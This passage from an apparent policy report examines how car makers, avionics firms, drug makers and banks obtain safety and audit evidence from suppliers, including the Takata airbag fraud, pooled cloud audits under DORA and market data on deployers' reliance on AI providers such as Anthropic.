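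The same rule covers far more complicated parts. *Safety Analysis of NXP High Performance Layerscape Multicore Processors* (Waters, 2019) gives the schedule for a network processor that NXP, a Dutch chip maker, offers to the car industry. NXP scheduled the part approval file for June 2018 and an updated one for January 2019 because the chip had a new package (the casing around the silicon), though the circuit inside apparently stayed the same.

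Most of these accounts come from firms that sell training, software or parts. They are reliable enough about what the rules require, but they don't show how often suppliers report a change late or not at all.

### Subcontractors and ingredient makers

Aerospace has borrowed part approval from the car industry. Its standard, AS9145, combines this approval with a detailed inspection of the first part off the production line, as Kaizen Institute explains. Under AS9100, the sector's quality standard, a landing-gear maker must pass its customer's relevant requirements on to the forge that supplies it. It must also secure access to the forge's premises and records for itself, the aircraft maker and the aviation authorities, so the aircraft maker can inspect a factory with which it has no contract.

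Drug makers have less choice because the law requires them to oversee their suppliers. Since 2013, EU law has required them to audit the sites where their active ingredients are made, to verify that the manufacturers follow good manufacturing practice. A drug maker can use its own staff or a contractor for these audits, but it remains responsible either way. US law also treats supplier oversight as part of good manufacturing practice, and a medicine made without it counts as adulterated even if the medicine itself has no defect.

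A drug-ingredient plant with fifty customers could face fifty audits. To avoid this, the industry has set up shared programmes in which one auditor visits the plant and several drug makers use the report. The drug makers are rivals, but they all need the same evidence, and a regulator will ask each of them for it.

### Takata's false test reports

Car makers had this kind of access to Takata, a Japanese airbag supplier, but still missed a lethal defect for years. An airbag's inflator contains a propellant that burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which can degrade over years of heat and humidity. Degraded propellant burns too fast and can burst the inflator's metal housing, throwing fragments at the driver or passenger.

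Car makers set the performance specifications for Takata's airbag inflators, and Takata tested the inflators and reported the results. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in a US federal court. It admitted that since about 2000 it had known that some inflators fell short of the specifications and that some had ruptured in testing. It had hidden this from car makers by sending them false reports that showed the inflators passing.

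The defect came to light through crashes. An inflator ruptured in a Honda in Alabama in 2004, and Honda and Takata treated it as an anomaly. Honda's first recall, in November 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars because the two companies blamed a production fault in a limited batch. More inflators then ruptured in cars outside that batch, and the recalls widened repeatedly.

Ten car makers then jointly hired Orbital ATK, a rocket manufacturer with expertise in propellants, to find the cause. In early 2016 it attributed the ruptures to a combination of propellant without a drying agent, housings that could let moisture in, and years of exposure to heat and humidity. The recalls, already under way, would eventually cover about 67 million inflators in the United States alone.

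Besides being vulnerable to fraud, part approval mainly checks whether a factory can make a part consistently, which it can do even when the design is flawed. The tests that mattered also had to measure ageing, which a sample fresh from the line can't show. Independent tests of inflators taken from old cars found the cause, and the car makers' contracts had not stopped them from commissioning such tests sooner. They had accepted the supplier's figures, much as a deployer accepts a provider's published test results.

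### Why suppliers accept these terms

A buyer's drawing gives both sides a standard for judging a part, and measurable tolerances make that standard easy to apply, but part approval doesn't strictly require either. According to 16949 Store, approval also covers standard catalogue parts unless the customer formally waives it. Texas Instruments, for example, sells the same chips to many customers, with a datasheet as the standard instead of a buyer's drawing. Its *Automotive PPAP* describes an online portal where customers who use the chips in cars can request the approval documents.

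Long contracts probably matter more. A car model stays in production for years, so a supplier that refuses to provide a safety file may lose years of sales and its chance at the next model. NXP promises to keep making its car-qualified network chips for 15 years. Long contracts also tie the buyer down, since a car maker that wants to replace a pin halfway through a model's life must approve the new one from scratch. The buyer has the most power before it signs, which is a good reason to agree on the safety evidence at the quoting stage.

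Industrial buyers ask their suppliers for safety evidence because they are legally liable for what they sell. A car maker, for example, has to recall a car even if a supplier made the faulty part. Regulation also makes a buyer's threat to leave believable, because the buyer has no choice. If an ingredient maker refuses an audit, a European drug maker can't lawfully keep buying from it, even at a good price.

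The supplier must still want the sale. Waters notes that NXP would qualify more network chips for cars "with business justification", which presumably means enough expected orders. Buyers of aircraft electronics have liability, a regulator and long product lives, but they place few orders, so they show how much safety evidence these conditions can secure without large orders.

### Avionics makers and their chips

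*Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) points out that cars, phones and data centres now drive the processor market. Aerospace once mattered more to chip makers but now has limited influence over the devices they offer.

Aviation's certification rules are written for buyers with more influence over their suppliers than avionics companies have over makers of commercial processors. DO-254, for electronic hardware, and DO-178C, for software, call for evidence about the whole design process, including plans, requirements, reviews and tests. A processor designed for network equipment comes without that evidence. Assessors typically examine a project four times, from the plans to the finished product.

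DO-254 acknowledges that for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts, "design data is not available for review", according to the FAA's *Final Report for System-Level Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2017), a draft that the French avionics maker Thales wrote for the American aviation regulator and that is not official policy. Instead of reviewing design data, an avionics maker may verify its own equipment as a whole and manage its choice of components carefully. It can also draw on the chip's record in service, including outside aviation.

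The concession doesn't transfer any responsibility to the chip maker. According to GlobalSpec's summary of ARP7495, a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE, the firm that builds the chip into an aircraft system remains responsible for the result, even where missing design data keep that firm from fully assessing how the chip might fail.

Multicore processors made the problem worse. These chips run several programs at once on separate cores, which share memory and internal connections. If two programs need the memory at the same moment, one has to wait, and even a brief delay could make a flight control program miss its deadline. In January 2022 EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, published AMC 20-193, guidance on these chips that has ten objectives for the most critical equipment. One requires the avionics maker to identify the resources that programs share and verify that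 the programs' combined demands never exceed what the chip can supply. Another concerns settings that could change the chip's behavior if accidentally altered.

To meet these objectives, an engineer needs to know what happens inside the chip. In *Safety Implications of the use of system-on-chip (SoC)*, a study for EASA, Faubladier and Rambaud checked the published data on a selection of chips against the main methods of showing that a design is safe. They concluded that avionics makers might need the chip makers' help, or their confidential data, to meet the standards. Waters reports that NXP's network chips keep their settings in two groups of registers, one for ordinary configuration and one for debugging, and that the public documentation omits the second. Avionics makers do get errata, the chip makers' lists of known faults. The Thales engineers recommend plotting how fast new errata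 appear, though the list can stop growing while faults remain.

One response was to contain the chip's errors instead of verifying the chip. *Microprocessor Evaluations for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Applications* (Mahapatra, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes a five-phase project by the FAA and industry. The first two phases looked for a way to test commercial processors as components and found the task "becoming unworkable". The later phases assumed that the processor would misbehave and put a "safety net" around it, meaning higher-level equipment that detects abnormal behaviour and restores the system. The weakness, according to the Thales engineers, is that users generally don't know in detail what errors a chip contains, so they can't tailor the net to those errors and can only make it coarse.

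Aircraft began using multicore chips about 20 years after the chips first appeared. Sharp and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the chips' unpredictable timing, which would have caused problems even with full documentation.

### What Multi-Core for Avionics obtained

The avionics makers eventually got more information through a group started by Freescale, an American chip maker. Freescale announced the Multi-Core for Avionics working group (MCFA) in September 2011, though NXP, which later bought Freescale, dates the group's founding to 2008. Members included Boeing, Honeywell, BAE Systems, GE Aviation and Thales. The group aimed to define what information avionics makers needed about Freescale's processors.

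Freescale had commercial reasons to do this. It sold processors to all these firms, and answering one agreed list of questions costs less than answering ten different lists. NXP later said the group aimed to form a partnership with the industry, reach consensus on which data to request, and transfer basic information about chip design and verification.

The group also brought in the regulators. In January 2013, EASA hosted a three-day meeting in Cologne with 23 people from the companies, four from EASA and one from the FAA. Thales' *Successful Multi-Core For Avionics working group meeting with authorities* (2013) describes the meeting as the first time industry had met the authorities on this subject before the authorities issued definitive rules. The authorities wanted direction from industry, and the companies worked on common documentation so that members would approach certification in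 a similar way. A chip maker at such a meeting hears directly from the regulator what its customers will have to prove, so it has less reason to think that a customer is asking for too much.

NXP says the group gives members access to "normally-restricted multicore hardware IP", meaning proprietary details of the chips. *Multicore for avionics*, NXP's invitation to a two-day members' workshop, offers "technical insight not available in any manual" and time with the engineers who designed the systems. Texas Instruments, a competitor, had joined by October 2015, according to Warner (2015), which suggests that openness had become a selling point.

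However, NXP says the group neither compels it to disclose proprietary data nor expects it to comply with DO-254. Avionics makers received explanations and some confidential documents, but nothing like a car maker's right to inspect a factory. NXP and its partners wrote most of the accounts of what members receive. These accounts are decent evidence that members received restricted information, but they hardly show that it was enough.

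Wind River's *Civil Certification of Multi-core Processing Systems in Commercial Avionics* describes how one MCFA member, Collins Aerospace, used the group. Collins warned that without the manufacturer's proprietary design information "it may be impossible to completely understand the device's behavior". It formed confidential relationships with its chip and operating system vendors, partly through MCFA. When Collins chose its chip, one criterion was the manufacturer's past support for civil certification, according to Wind River (2022). Collins first picked one Freescale processor and then moved to a newer one from the same family of suppliers, so Freescale did not lose out from the change. Still, a customer too small to demand disclosure can reward it by scoring suppliers on their help with certification.

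### Documents written for an unknown buyer

ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, lets suppliers document a component before anyone has ordered it. Normally the car maker works out what could go wrong in a particular vehicle and gives its suppliers safety requirements based on that. The maker of a general-purpose chip has no particular vehicle in mind, so it may develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". It writes down the requirements it expects and what it assumes about the surrounding system, such as an external monitor that restarts the chip if it freezes. It then shows that the chip is safe enough under those assumptions.

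The buyer has to check each assumption against its own design. If the car has no external monitor, the buyer must add one or show that the car is safe without one. The supplier can take responsibility for the chip without making promises about cars whose designs it has not seen.

NXP's presentation of its network chips to the car industry doesn't use the term, but it shows how much the assumptions can matter. NXP didn't design these chips for cars, and they lack some safety hardware that its automotive chips have. Waters gives failure rates for one of them under three sets of assumptions about the customer's system. The first column below relies on NXP's own reliability data and the second on a published method for estimating failure rates. Both columns assume that half of all faults are harmless.

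| What the surrounding system does | NXP's data (failures per billion hours) | Published method (failures per billion hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the chip's basic error correction | 245 | 672 |
| Also detects corrupted data and forbidden memory access | 185 | 534 |
| Also has a separate safety chip, and monitors power and clock signals | 76 | 163 |

NXP was aiming for the second-lowest of the standard's four safety levels, where the usual target is fewer than 100 failures per billion hours. Only one of the six figures, 76, meets that target. It uses NXP's own data and assumes a well-equipped customer, and it doubles to 152 if no faults are assumed to be harmless. A buyer needs to see these assumptions with the figure to know what to build and which of NXP's claims to question.

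This arrangement suits buyers with little bargaining power because the supplier writes one document for all its customers. But the supplier can also make convenient assumptions in that document, and customers can do little about them even if they notice.

### When no documents exist

Makers of medical devices sometimes have to use software whose developers kept no adequate records, or never meant it for medical use. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls this "software of unknown provenance". An ordinary operating system inside an infusion pump would qualify. The standard allows the pump maker to use it but requires them to do the extra work.

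The manufacturer must state what the software has to do and what hardware and other software it needs to run properly. The manufacturer also records the exact version. It must review any list of known bugs the developer publishes and judge whether any could contribute to a hazard. It must also plan for updates and the end of support. Where a failure could hurt someone, it adds protection outside the software. For example, the pump might have a separate circuit that stops the motor if the flow exceeds a safe rate, regardless of what the operating system is doing.

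Apart from the bug list, these measures don't need the supplier's cooperation, so they give the supplier no reason to improve. They also work only if the buyer can recognise a dangerous output from outside the system. It is easy to check a flow rate against a limit, but hard to notice that a chart summary has left out an allergy.

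## How banks obtained audit rights from cloud providers

Banks rent servers mainly from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, which sell much the same service to everyone. If the servers that run a bank's payments stop, the payments stop too. The bank can therefore do much less to protect itself than the maker of an infusion pump, which can put a safety circuit around software it doesn't trust. Banks' dealings with cloud providers are probably the closest precedent for companies that deploy AI, and some of the suppliers are the same. Google develops frontier models, and all three companies resell other developers' models on their cloud platforms.

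### Certificates in place of visits

Cloud companies built their business on standard contracts. Their data centres hold many customers' data, so an inspection by one bank could expose another customer's secrets, and thousands of separate inspections would be unworkable. Instead of inspections, the companies offered SOC 2 reports and certificates such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

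These documents are easy to share, but the customer cannot choose what the assessor examines. A bank may find that the report omits a service the bank uses, or describes a control without explaining how that control recently failed.

Guidance from the FDIC (2024), an American bank regulator, lets a bank oversee its cloud provider partly by evaluating independent audits and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), and by checking that the provider has fixed the problems they found. If the controls in the provider's contract fall short of the bank's standards, the bank may decide it needs additional controls. Avionics makers similarly added safeguards around chips they couldn't inspect.

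American banks still had trouble getting information from cloud providers. In a 2023 report, the US Treasury listed the providers' lack of transparency among six main challenges because it made it harder for banks to vet and monitor them, according to the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal. Government and industry then worked together on a 21-page reference tool for cloud contracts. One of its 16 sections covers audits by banks and regulators (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), but the tool is voluntary, so cloud providers don't have to follow it.

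### What European supervisors required of banks

European supervisors went further. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for the EU's bank supervisors, issued recommendations on cloud services in December 2017 and replaced them with broader outsourcing guidelines in 2019. The guidelines required a bank's contracts for critical or important functions, such as payments, to give the bank and its supervisor access to the supplier's premises and systems and the right to audit them. The bank could use certificates, but it couldn't rely on them alone indefinitely.

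These guidelines placed no duty on cloud companies. A cloud company could refuse the audit clause, but a bank that signed without it had to answer to its supervisor. A company that refused therefore risked losing the critical work of every bank the guidelines covered, and a bank's negotiator could truthfully say that the clause was required.

The 2019 guidelines shaped financial firms' contracts across the EU for seven years, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026). On 18 September 2026 the EBA published their replacement, which covers only services other than information and communication technology (ICT). It keeps much of the substance, including the duty to have an exit strategy for critical functions (Mondaq, *Beyond Outsourcing*). A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), now covers cloud computing and would in most cases cover an AI model that a bank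 rents online.

### A pooled audit of Amazon's cloud

A right to audit AWS is of limited use to a bank with few staff who can carry out an audit. European financial institutions therefore audit cloud companies together through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), which AWS describes as a not-for-profit association of regulated firms. Commerzbank, a large German bank, takes part. By AWS's count, the group audited it for the fifth year in a row in 2023, so the first audit must have been in about 2019.

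In each audit, the banks first settle the scope, and AWS runs sessions to teach the auditors how its services work. The auditors then assess AWS's policies, procedures and controls through fieldwork, partly remote and partly on site, according to AWS News' *AWS completes CCAG 2023 community audit for financial services customers in Europe* (2024), a summary of Amazon's announcement.

Fieldwork for the 2024 audit took place at two locations, in Europe and North America. The audit covered data protection, incident response, access controls and operational resilience (AWS News, *AWS successfully completes CCAG 2024 pooled audit with European financial institutions*, 2025). The auditors worked from the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security controls published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. To check a control on staff access, for instance, an auditor might pick 25 people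 who left the company last year and compare each one's last day with the day their access ended.

The banks share the audit work and the results. According to a BrightTALK webcast with Commerzbank staff, participants agree on a scope, a method and a compensation structure that reflects the collective effort. This partly addresses the free-rider problem, since a bank that lends auditors shouldn't have to subsidise one that lends none. The participants can then use the findings to meet their own regulatory obligations.

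Non-members see only an announcement, so they can learn that an audit took place but not whether the auditors found anything wrong. AWS, for example, says that it "successfully" completed the 2024 audit. Nearly all public information about these audits comes from the audited companies, which use the audits in their marketing.

The audits are slow for AI. The summary of the 2024 audit appeared in July 2025, though members may well have received their results earlier. Even so, a yearly audit would suit a data centre better than a model whose filters change every few weeks.

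Banks can audit a cloud provider without visiting its sites. Google completed its 2020 audit with CCAG entirely remotely because of the pandemic, according to *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021). Banks can also hire an outside firm. WCIT (2025), a London association of IT professionals, announced a pooled cloud audit that the accounting firm Grant Thornton had carried out for British and international banks. WCIT called it the first of its kind, which seems inconsistent with five years of CCAG audits, but the arrangement could suit AI deployers that have no auditors to contribute to a pooled audit.

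### What DORA added

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, turned much of this guidance into law. It requires financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts for ICT services. The terms listed in Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, a law firm's alert, include incident notification, termination rights, the return of data, terms on subcontractors, and audit and inspection rights.

The strictest terms apply when a service supports a critical or important function. The bank needs an unrestricted right to inspect and audit the supplier, though they may agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. The supplier must also take part in threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against the bank's live systems. These terms probably all apply if a bank uses an AI model to decide which payments to block, but they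 may not apply if it uses the same model to draft advertisements.

DORA's detailed rules treat certificates much as the EBA did. For critical functions, a bank may use a certificate or a supplier's own audit report if it has checked that the document covers the systems the bank depends on, but over time it can't rely on such documents alone. The bank must also be able to ask for a wider scope, and it must keep its right to audit the supplier, alone or with other customers.

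The law also created direct supervision of suppliers that the whole financial sector depends on. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, choose which suppliers to supervise. In the first round, they collected the registers of ICT contracts that financial firms must keep, assessed how important and how replaceable each supplier was, and heard objections before deciding (ESAs, 2025). Because the process starts from existing contracts, a new kind of supplier is likely to be chosen only after banks depend on it.

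Each designated supplier has a lead overseer, which can investigate it, inspect its premises and fine it for withholding information, but can only recommend changes. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the European Central Bank (ECB) says it will tell affected banks about risks identified in these recommendations, so some findings reach customers. The banks remain responsible for their own use of the service.

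According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, the supervisors have about 30 staff for this work, or fewer than two for each supplier on the first list. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) write in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators may have limited control over cloud providers even where the list includes their EU subsidiaries. Limited control would be a bigger problem with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose training records and engineers are mostly in the United States.

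### Who is on the lists

The ESAs published the first DORA list on 18 November 2025, and Libnanews still referred to it a year later. It has 19 suppliers, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts into cloud companies, data centres, network operators and makers of technology for financial firms. Google is on the list through its cloud business, as are Amazon and Microsoft, which also train their own AI models, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

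A similar British regime for "critical third parties" took effect on 1 January 2025. In January 2026 a committee of MPs recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence on possible designations (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

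HM Treasury designated four cloud companies in July, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. It designated five more firms in November, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. By the end of that month, the designated firms included cloud providers, as the MPs had wanted, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

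| List | Date | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under DORA | 18 November 2025 | 19, including European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services |
| UK, first group | 13 July 2026 | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| UK, second group | November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

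The eight names in the first row come from National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

Google's presence on both lists doesn't mean that regulators examine its AI model, Gemini. British oversight covers only the services that are systemic for the financial sector. An AI model on Google's platform could be covered if enough banks came to rely on it for essential work. The same question of coverage arises with Claude, which banks can use through Amazon's platform. An audit of Amazon could show who has access to a bank's prompts, but Amazon didn't train Claude and may know little more about its faults than the bank does.

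British financial firms already rely heavily on outside AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, meaning those that matter most (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That category is broader than frontier models, so the figure overstates dependence on the few companies that make them. The Treasury can still designate AI developers, and the law doesn't limit the number of designations, though the government expects the total to stay small.

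### What the banks achieved themselves

Banks obtained the audit right itself mainly because of their supervisors. American banks are as large and as valuable to cloud companies as European banks, yet the US Treasury found in 2023 that cloud companies still gave them too little information. By then, European banks had been auditing AWS together for about four years. The American banks' joint effort produced a voluntary tool. The comparison is rough, partly because American regulators can legally examine companies that provide certain services to banks, which may have made audits by the banks seem less urgent.

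A mandate also solves the free-rider problem. When every bank in Europe has to ask for the same clause, none can save money by leaving the demand to its competitors, and a supplier can't get a bank to drop the clause by offering a discount. Regulation makes a bank's threat to walk away more believable, as it does for European drug makers.

The supervisors' rules allowed banks to audit together, but the banks themselves had to find the auditors, agree on what to examine and divide the cost. Working together let them visit AWS every year under a legal right that most could hardly have used alone, and it spared AWS dozens of separate audits. AWS also has a commercial interest in the audits, because a bank that can satisfy its supervisor can move more of its work to the cloud.

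Banks seem not to have needed direct supervision of cloud providers to obtain audits, since the first CCAG audit of AWS came about six years before DORA applied. At that point, the banks had guidance addressed to them, a shared need for the same evidence, and suppliers that wanted their business. AI deployers in most industries also have suppliers that want their business, and perhaps a shared need for the same evidence, but they have no supervisor who will object if they buy without an audit clause.

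### Checking controls and checking behaviour

A cloud auditor checks whether a supplier does what it is supposed to do. Several of a bank's questions about an AI provider are also of this kind, but some of the most important are not.

| What the bank wants to know | What auditors would examine | Would the cloud method work? |
|---|---|---|
| Who at the provider can read the bank's prompts? | Access lists and logs | Yes |
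| Did the provider change a filter without telling customers? | The change log, compared with the notices it sent | Yes, if the log is complete |
| Did it follow its own rules before releasing a model? | Test records, approvals, interviews with staff | Mostly, with auditors who understand the tests |
| Does the model give customers wrong answers about loans? | The model's answers to realistic questions | No, someone has to test the model |
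| Will an AI agent move money without permission? | The bank's whole system, under attack | Only in part, through penetration testing |

The first three rows cover a good part of Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level. A pooled audit could check them with few new methods.

Testing behaviour is harder, partly because a sample of questions can miss rare errors. If an auditor asks a model 300 loan questions and finds no wrong answers, the model's error rate could still be as high as 1%. That figure comes from a common rule of thumb, which sets the upper limit at 95% confidence to 3 divided by the number of trials. A bank whose assistant answers a million questions a month could therefore be giving up to 10,000 wrong answers. This estimate assumes that customers ask the same kinds of question as the auditor.

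The banks would also have to agree on what counts as a wrong answer from a model, which is harder than agreeing on a standard for removing a former employee's access. They all want that access removed, but a mortgage lender and a currency trader want different things from a model, and each adds its own instructions and data. The pooled audit would therefore have to be limited to the provider's tests, records and safeguards, and each bank would test its own product.

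Penetration testing is the part of DORA closest to a behavioural test, because the testers attack a working system instead of reading about it. They could try to trick a bank's AI agent into paying a false invoice. But the tests look for ways an attacker could do harm, and a model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. A model that consistently gives wrong answers about mortgage rules might easily pass a resilience test if it is always available.

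### What supervisors did about AI in 2026

On 31 July, the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) reported that supervisors had questioned designated suppliers about the new risks from frontier AI and how the suppliers were managing them. The supervisors expected to cover those risks in their 2027 examinations. They were concerned about cyberattacks that frontier models make faster and easier. They might ask a cloud company how quickly it fixes a weakness that an AI model could find, but not whether the company's own model gives sound advice.

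Mondaq's alert on frontier AI points out that the statement puts no new duty on AI providers. But the alert predicts that banks will ask these providers more detailed questions, including about models' limitations and failure modes, and that the vetting will come to resemble what cloud companies already face. It comes from lawyers who advise suppliers on such contracts and so are well placed to see this coming, though law firms also have a reason to tell clients to expect more scrutiny.

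The Bank of England considered going beyond its existing rules. On 30 June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. She described measures to help markets survive a failure, including switches to stop trading and arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions.

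Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, put more weight on examining the models themselves. He wrote that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination in testing frontier models before wider deployment (Investment International, *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*). In September he argued that powerful AI must be understood and controlled before governments turn to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). Public bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute, rather than banks, would probably run such tests.

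Three US regulators asked banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down, according to sources quoted in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). One of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published a framework for its examiners on 4 November. It covers AI agents and generative AI, and one of its six pillars is assurance, which means checking that controls work (National Law Review, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*).

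According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks, and its language is largely permissive. An American bank that wants to audit its AI provider therefore can't cite the framework to argue that it has no choice, an argument that worked well for European banks with cloud companies.

Indian banks may have a firmer basis for such demands. *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI*, by the lawyers Viswanathan and Wadehra, argues that the central bank's outsourcing rules already cover banks' use of AI models for work such as credit decisions and fraud detection. If a bank depends heavily enough on such a model, its board must review the arrangement every six months. The two lawyers wrote after Anthropic, on a US government directive of 12 June, barred customers outside the United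 States from its two most advanced models. They expect contracts with AI developers to excuse the developer when a government order cuts off access, and they doubt that banks could run comparable models themselves. The rules require an Indian bank to consider alternative suppliers in its contingency plan, but the main models they name as in use in India are all American.

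## Market data on how deployers depend on AI providers

A deployer has power over a provider if it can buy elsewhere and losing its revenue would hurt the provider. Both conditions became easier to judge on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published customer figures in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale. Anthropic depends heavily on a few customers and could replace almost any of the others within days.

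### A map drawn from public documents

The broadest map of the industry comes from Cen and colleagues, who started with 36 organisations that develop large models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. For each one, they searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for news of partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract the relationships from the documents they found. They dropped every organisation that came up fewer than three times, which left 4,520.

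Among the 1,204 companies whose ties involve AI models, the best-connected tenth holds about 85% of the ties. The concentration would be the same if about 28 companies shared all the ties equally. For chips and computing power, the equivalent number is about 18.

The figure of 28 equal suppliers shouldn't reassure deployers much, because it doesn't measure market shares. It counts a pilot project as much as a billion-dollar contract, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show higher concentration. The starting list, however, probably makes the market look more concentrated than it is. Every search began with a model developer, so the map is densest around the large developers, and starting from hospitals or software vendors might make them look less central.

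Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. The share of the best-connected tenth has grown since late 2023, but so has the number of equally connected companies, which would normally indicate falling concentration. The trend in concentration is therefore less clear than its level.

To find chokepoints, they grouped organisations that deal mostly with each other into clusters, then counted each organisation's partners in other clusters. For AI models, OpenAI has 213 such partners, Google 177, Anthropic 168 and Meta 104. For chips and computing power, Nvidia has 165 and AMD, in second place, has 48. The researchers infer that the network is sensitive to a failure at any of the best-connected companies. This inference is more convincing for Nvidia than for OpenAI, because a firm that deals with OpenAI may well deal with Google or Anthropic too, and the map doesn't show how easily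 it could switch providers.

### Many businesses pay two providers

Ramp, an American corporate card company, can see which of its business customers pay for AI. In September 2026, 55.9% of these customers paid for AI, 43.8% paid Anthropic, and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*.

These figures imply that many businesses multi-home (use several suppliers of the same kind of service at once). The shares that pay Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 84.4%, but only 55.9% of businesses pay for any AI, so at least 28.5% of businesses, or just over half of those that pay for AI, must have paid both companies.

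Paying two providers is easier than replacing one with the other. Duolingo uses GPT-4 in Duolingo Max and has let its employees use Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, but that doesn't mean it could quickly switch its language lessons to Claude. Ramp's data can't distinguish a company with a tested substitute from one whose departments prefer different products.

The choice is also narrower than the number of providers suggests. Less than 1% of Ramp's businesses were customers of Mistral, the main European provider. Ramp's figures cover American firms that chose its cards, so they are weak evidence about Europe or about very large corporations that pay in other ways. But they record actual payments, which makes them better evidence than a survey of what managers think their company uses.

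One percent of firms account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a typical firm can switch with little effect on either provider's revenue.

### What one customer is worth to Anthropic

In 2025, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*). Some investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two AI coding tools (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*). If the guess is right, Anthropic's most powerful customers were intermediaries. Both tools let users choose among several providers' models, so they could shift a lot of work away from Claude without signing up a new supplier.

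No single customer has been as important since. None accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest made up about a quarter, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The five largest made up 21% in the third quarter alone, according to figures that Sacra (2026), an investment research firm, took from the amended prospectus.

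Below these five, the amounts per customer quickly become small. In the year to September 2026, Anthropic had over 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000, and over 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Sacra estimates that the customers above $100,000 brought in $26.1 billion in total, or 74% of revenue. That averages about $2.2 million per customer and implies total revenue of about $35 billion.

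A deployer that pays $1 million a year is therefore one of Anthropic's larger customers, but it provides only about 0.003% of revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). That increase equals what more than 21,000 such customers pay in a quarter. The customers in the earlier bargaining example had $6 million margins, which made them large by this standard, but they still had to act together.

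The five largest customers each provide 5% of revenue on average. It would take a coalition of about 800 ordinary customers, each paying $2.2 million, to match that share, and many more if some were smaller firms.

Anthropic's existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as they had a year earlier, so when a customer leaves, Anthropic loses any later growth in that customer's spending as well as its current revenue. Anthropic also warns investors that many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending.

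Cloud companies have more bargaining power than most deployers. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The three companies also supply much of Anthropic's computing power. If they jointly requested a test report on behalf of their customers, Anthropic would find it hard to ignore the request.

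The three cloud providers have weaker reasons than their customers to ask Anthropic for safety information. Amazon owns roughly 9% of Anthropic, so it benefits from good safety but also from having no bad news come out before a share sale. All three compete with Anthropic in AI, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep technical details from them. Anthropic already warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms. However, Reuters reports that Anthropic contracts directly with customers who buy through the cloud marketplaces, so these deployers can put their questions to Anthropic itself.

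### Renewals and discounts

Large companies were renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers in November 2026, according to Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*. Software sellers traditionally use renewals to persuade customers to commit more money for the coming year, but some customers resisted, as the headline indicates.

Businesses that signed or saw such contracts told Kharazian that the customer has the better negotiating position. The concessions he describes in Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) are discounts on the list price. This evidence is second-hand and comes from an unknown number of businesses, but it fits Stigler's expectation that strong buyers will take their gains in money. It is unclear whether any of these customers also asked for safety documentation.

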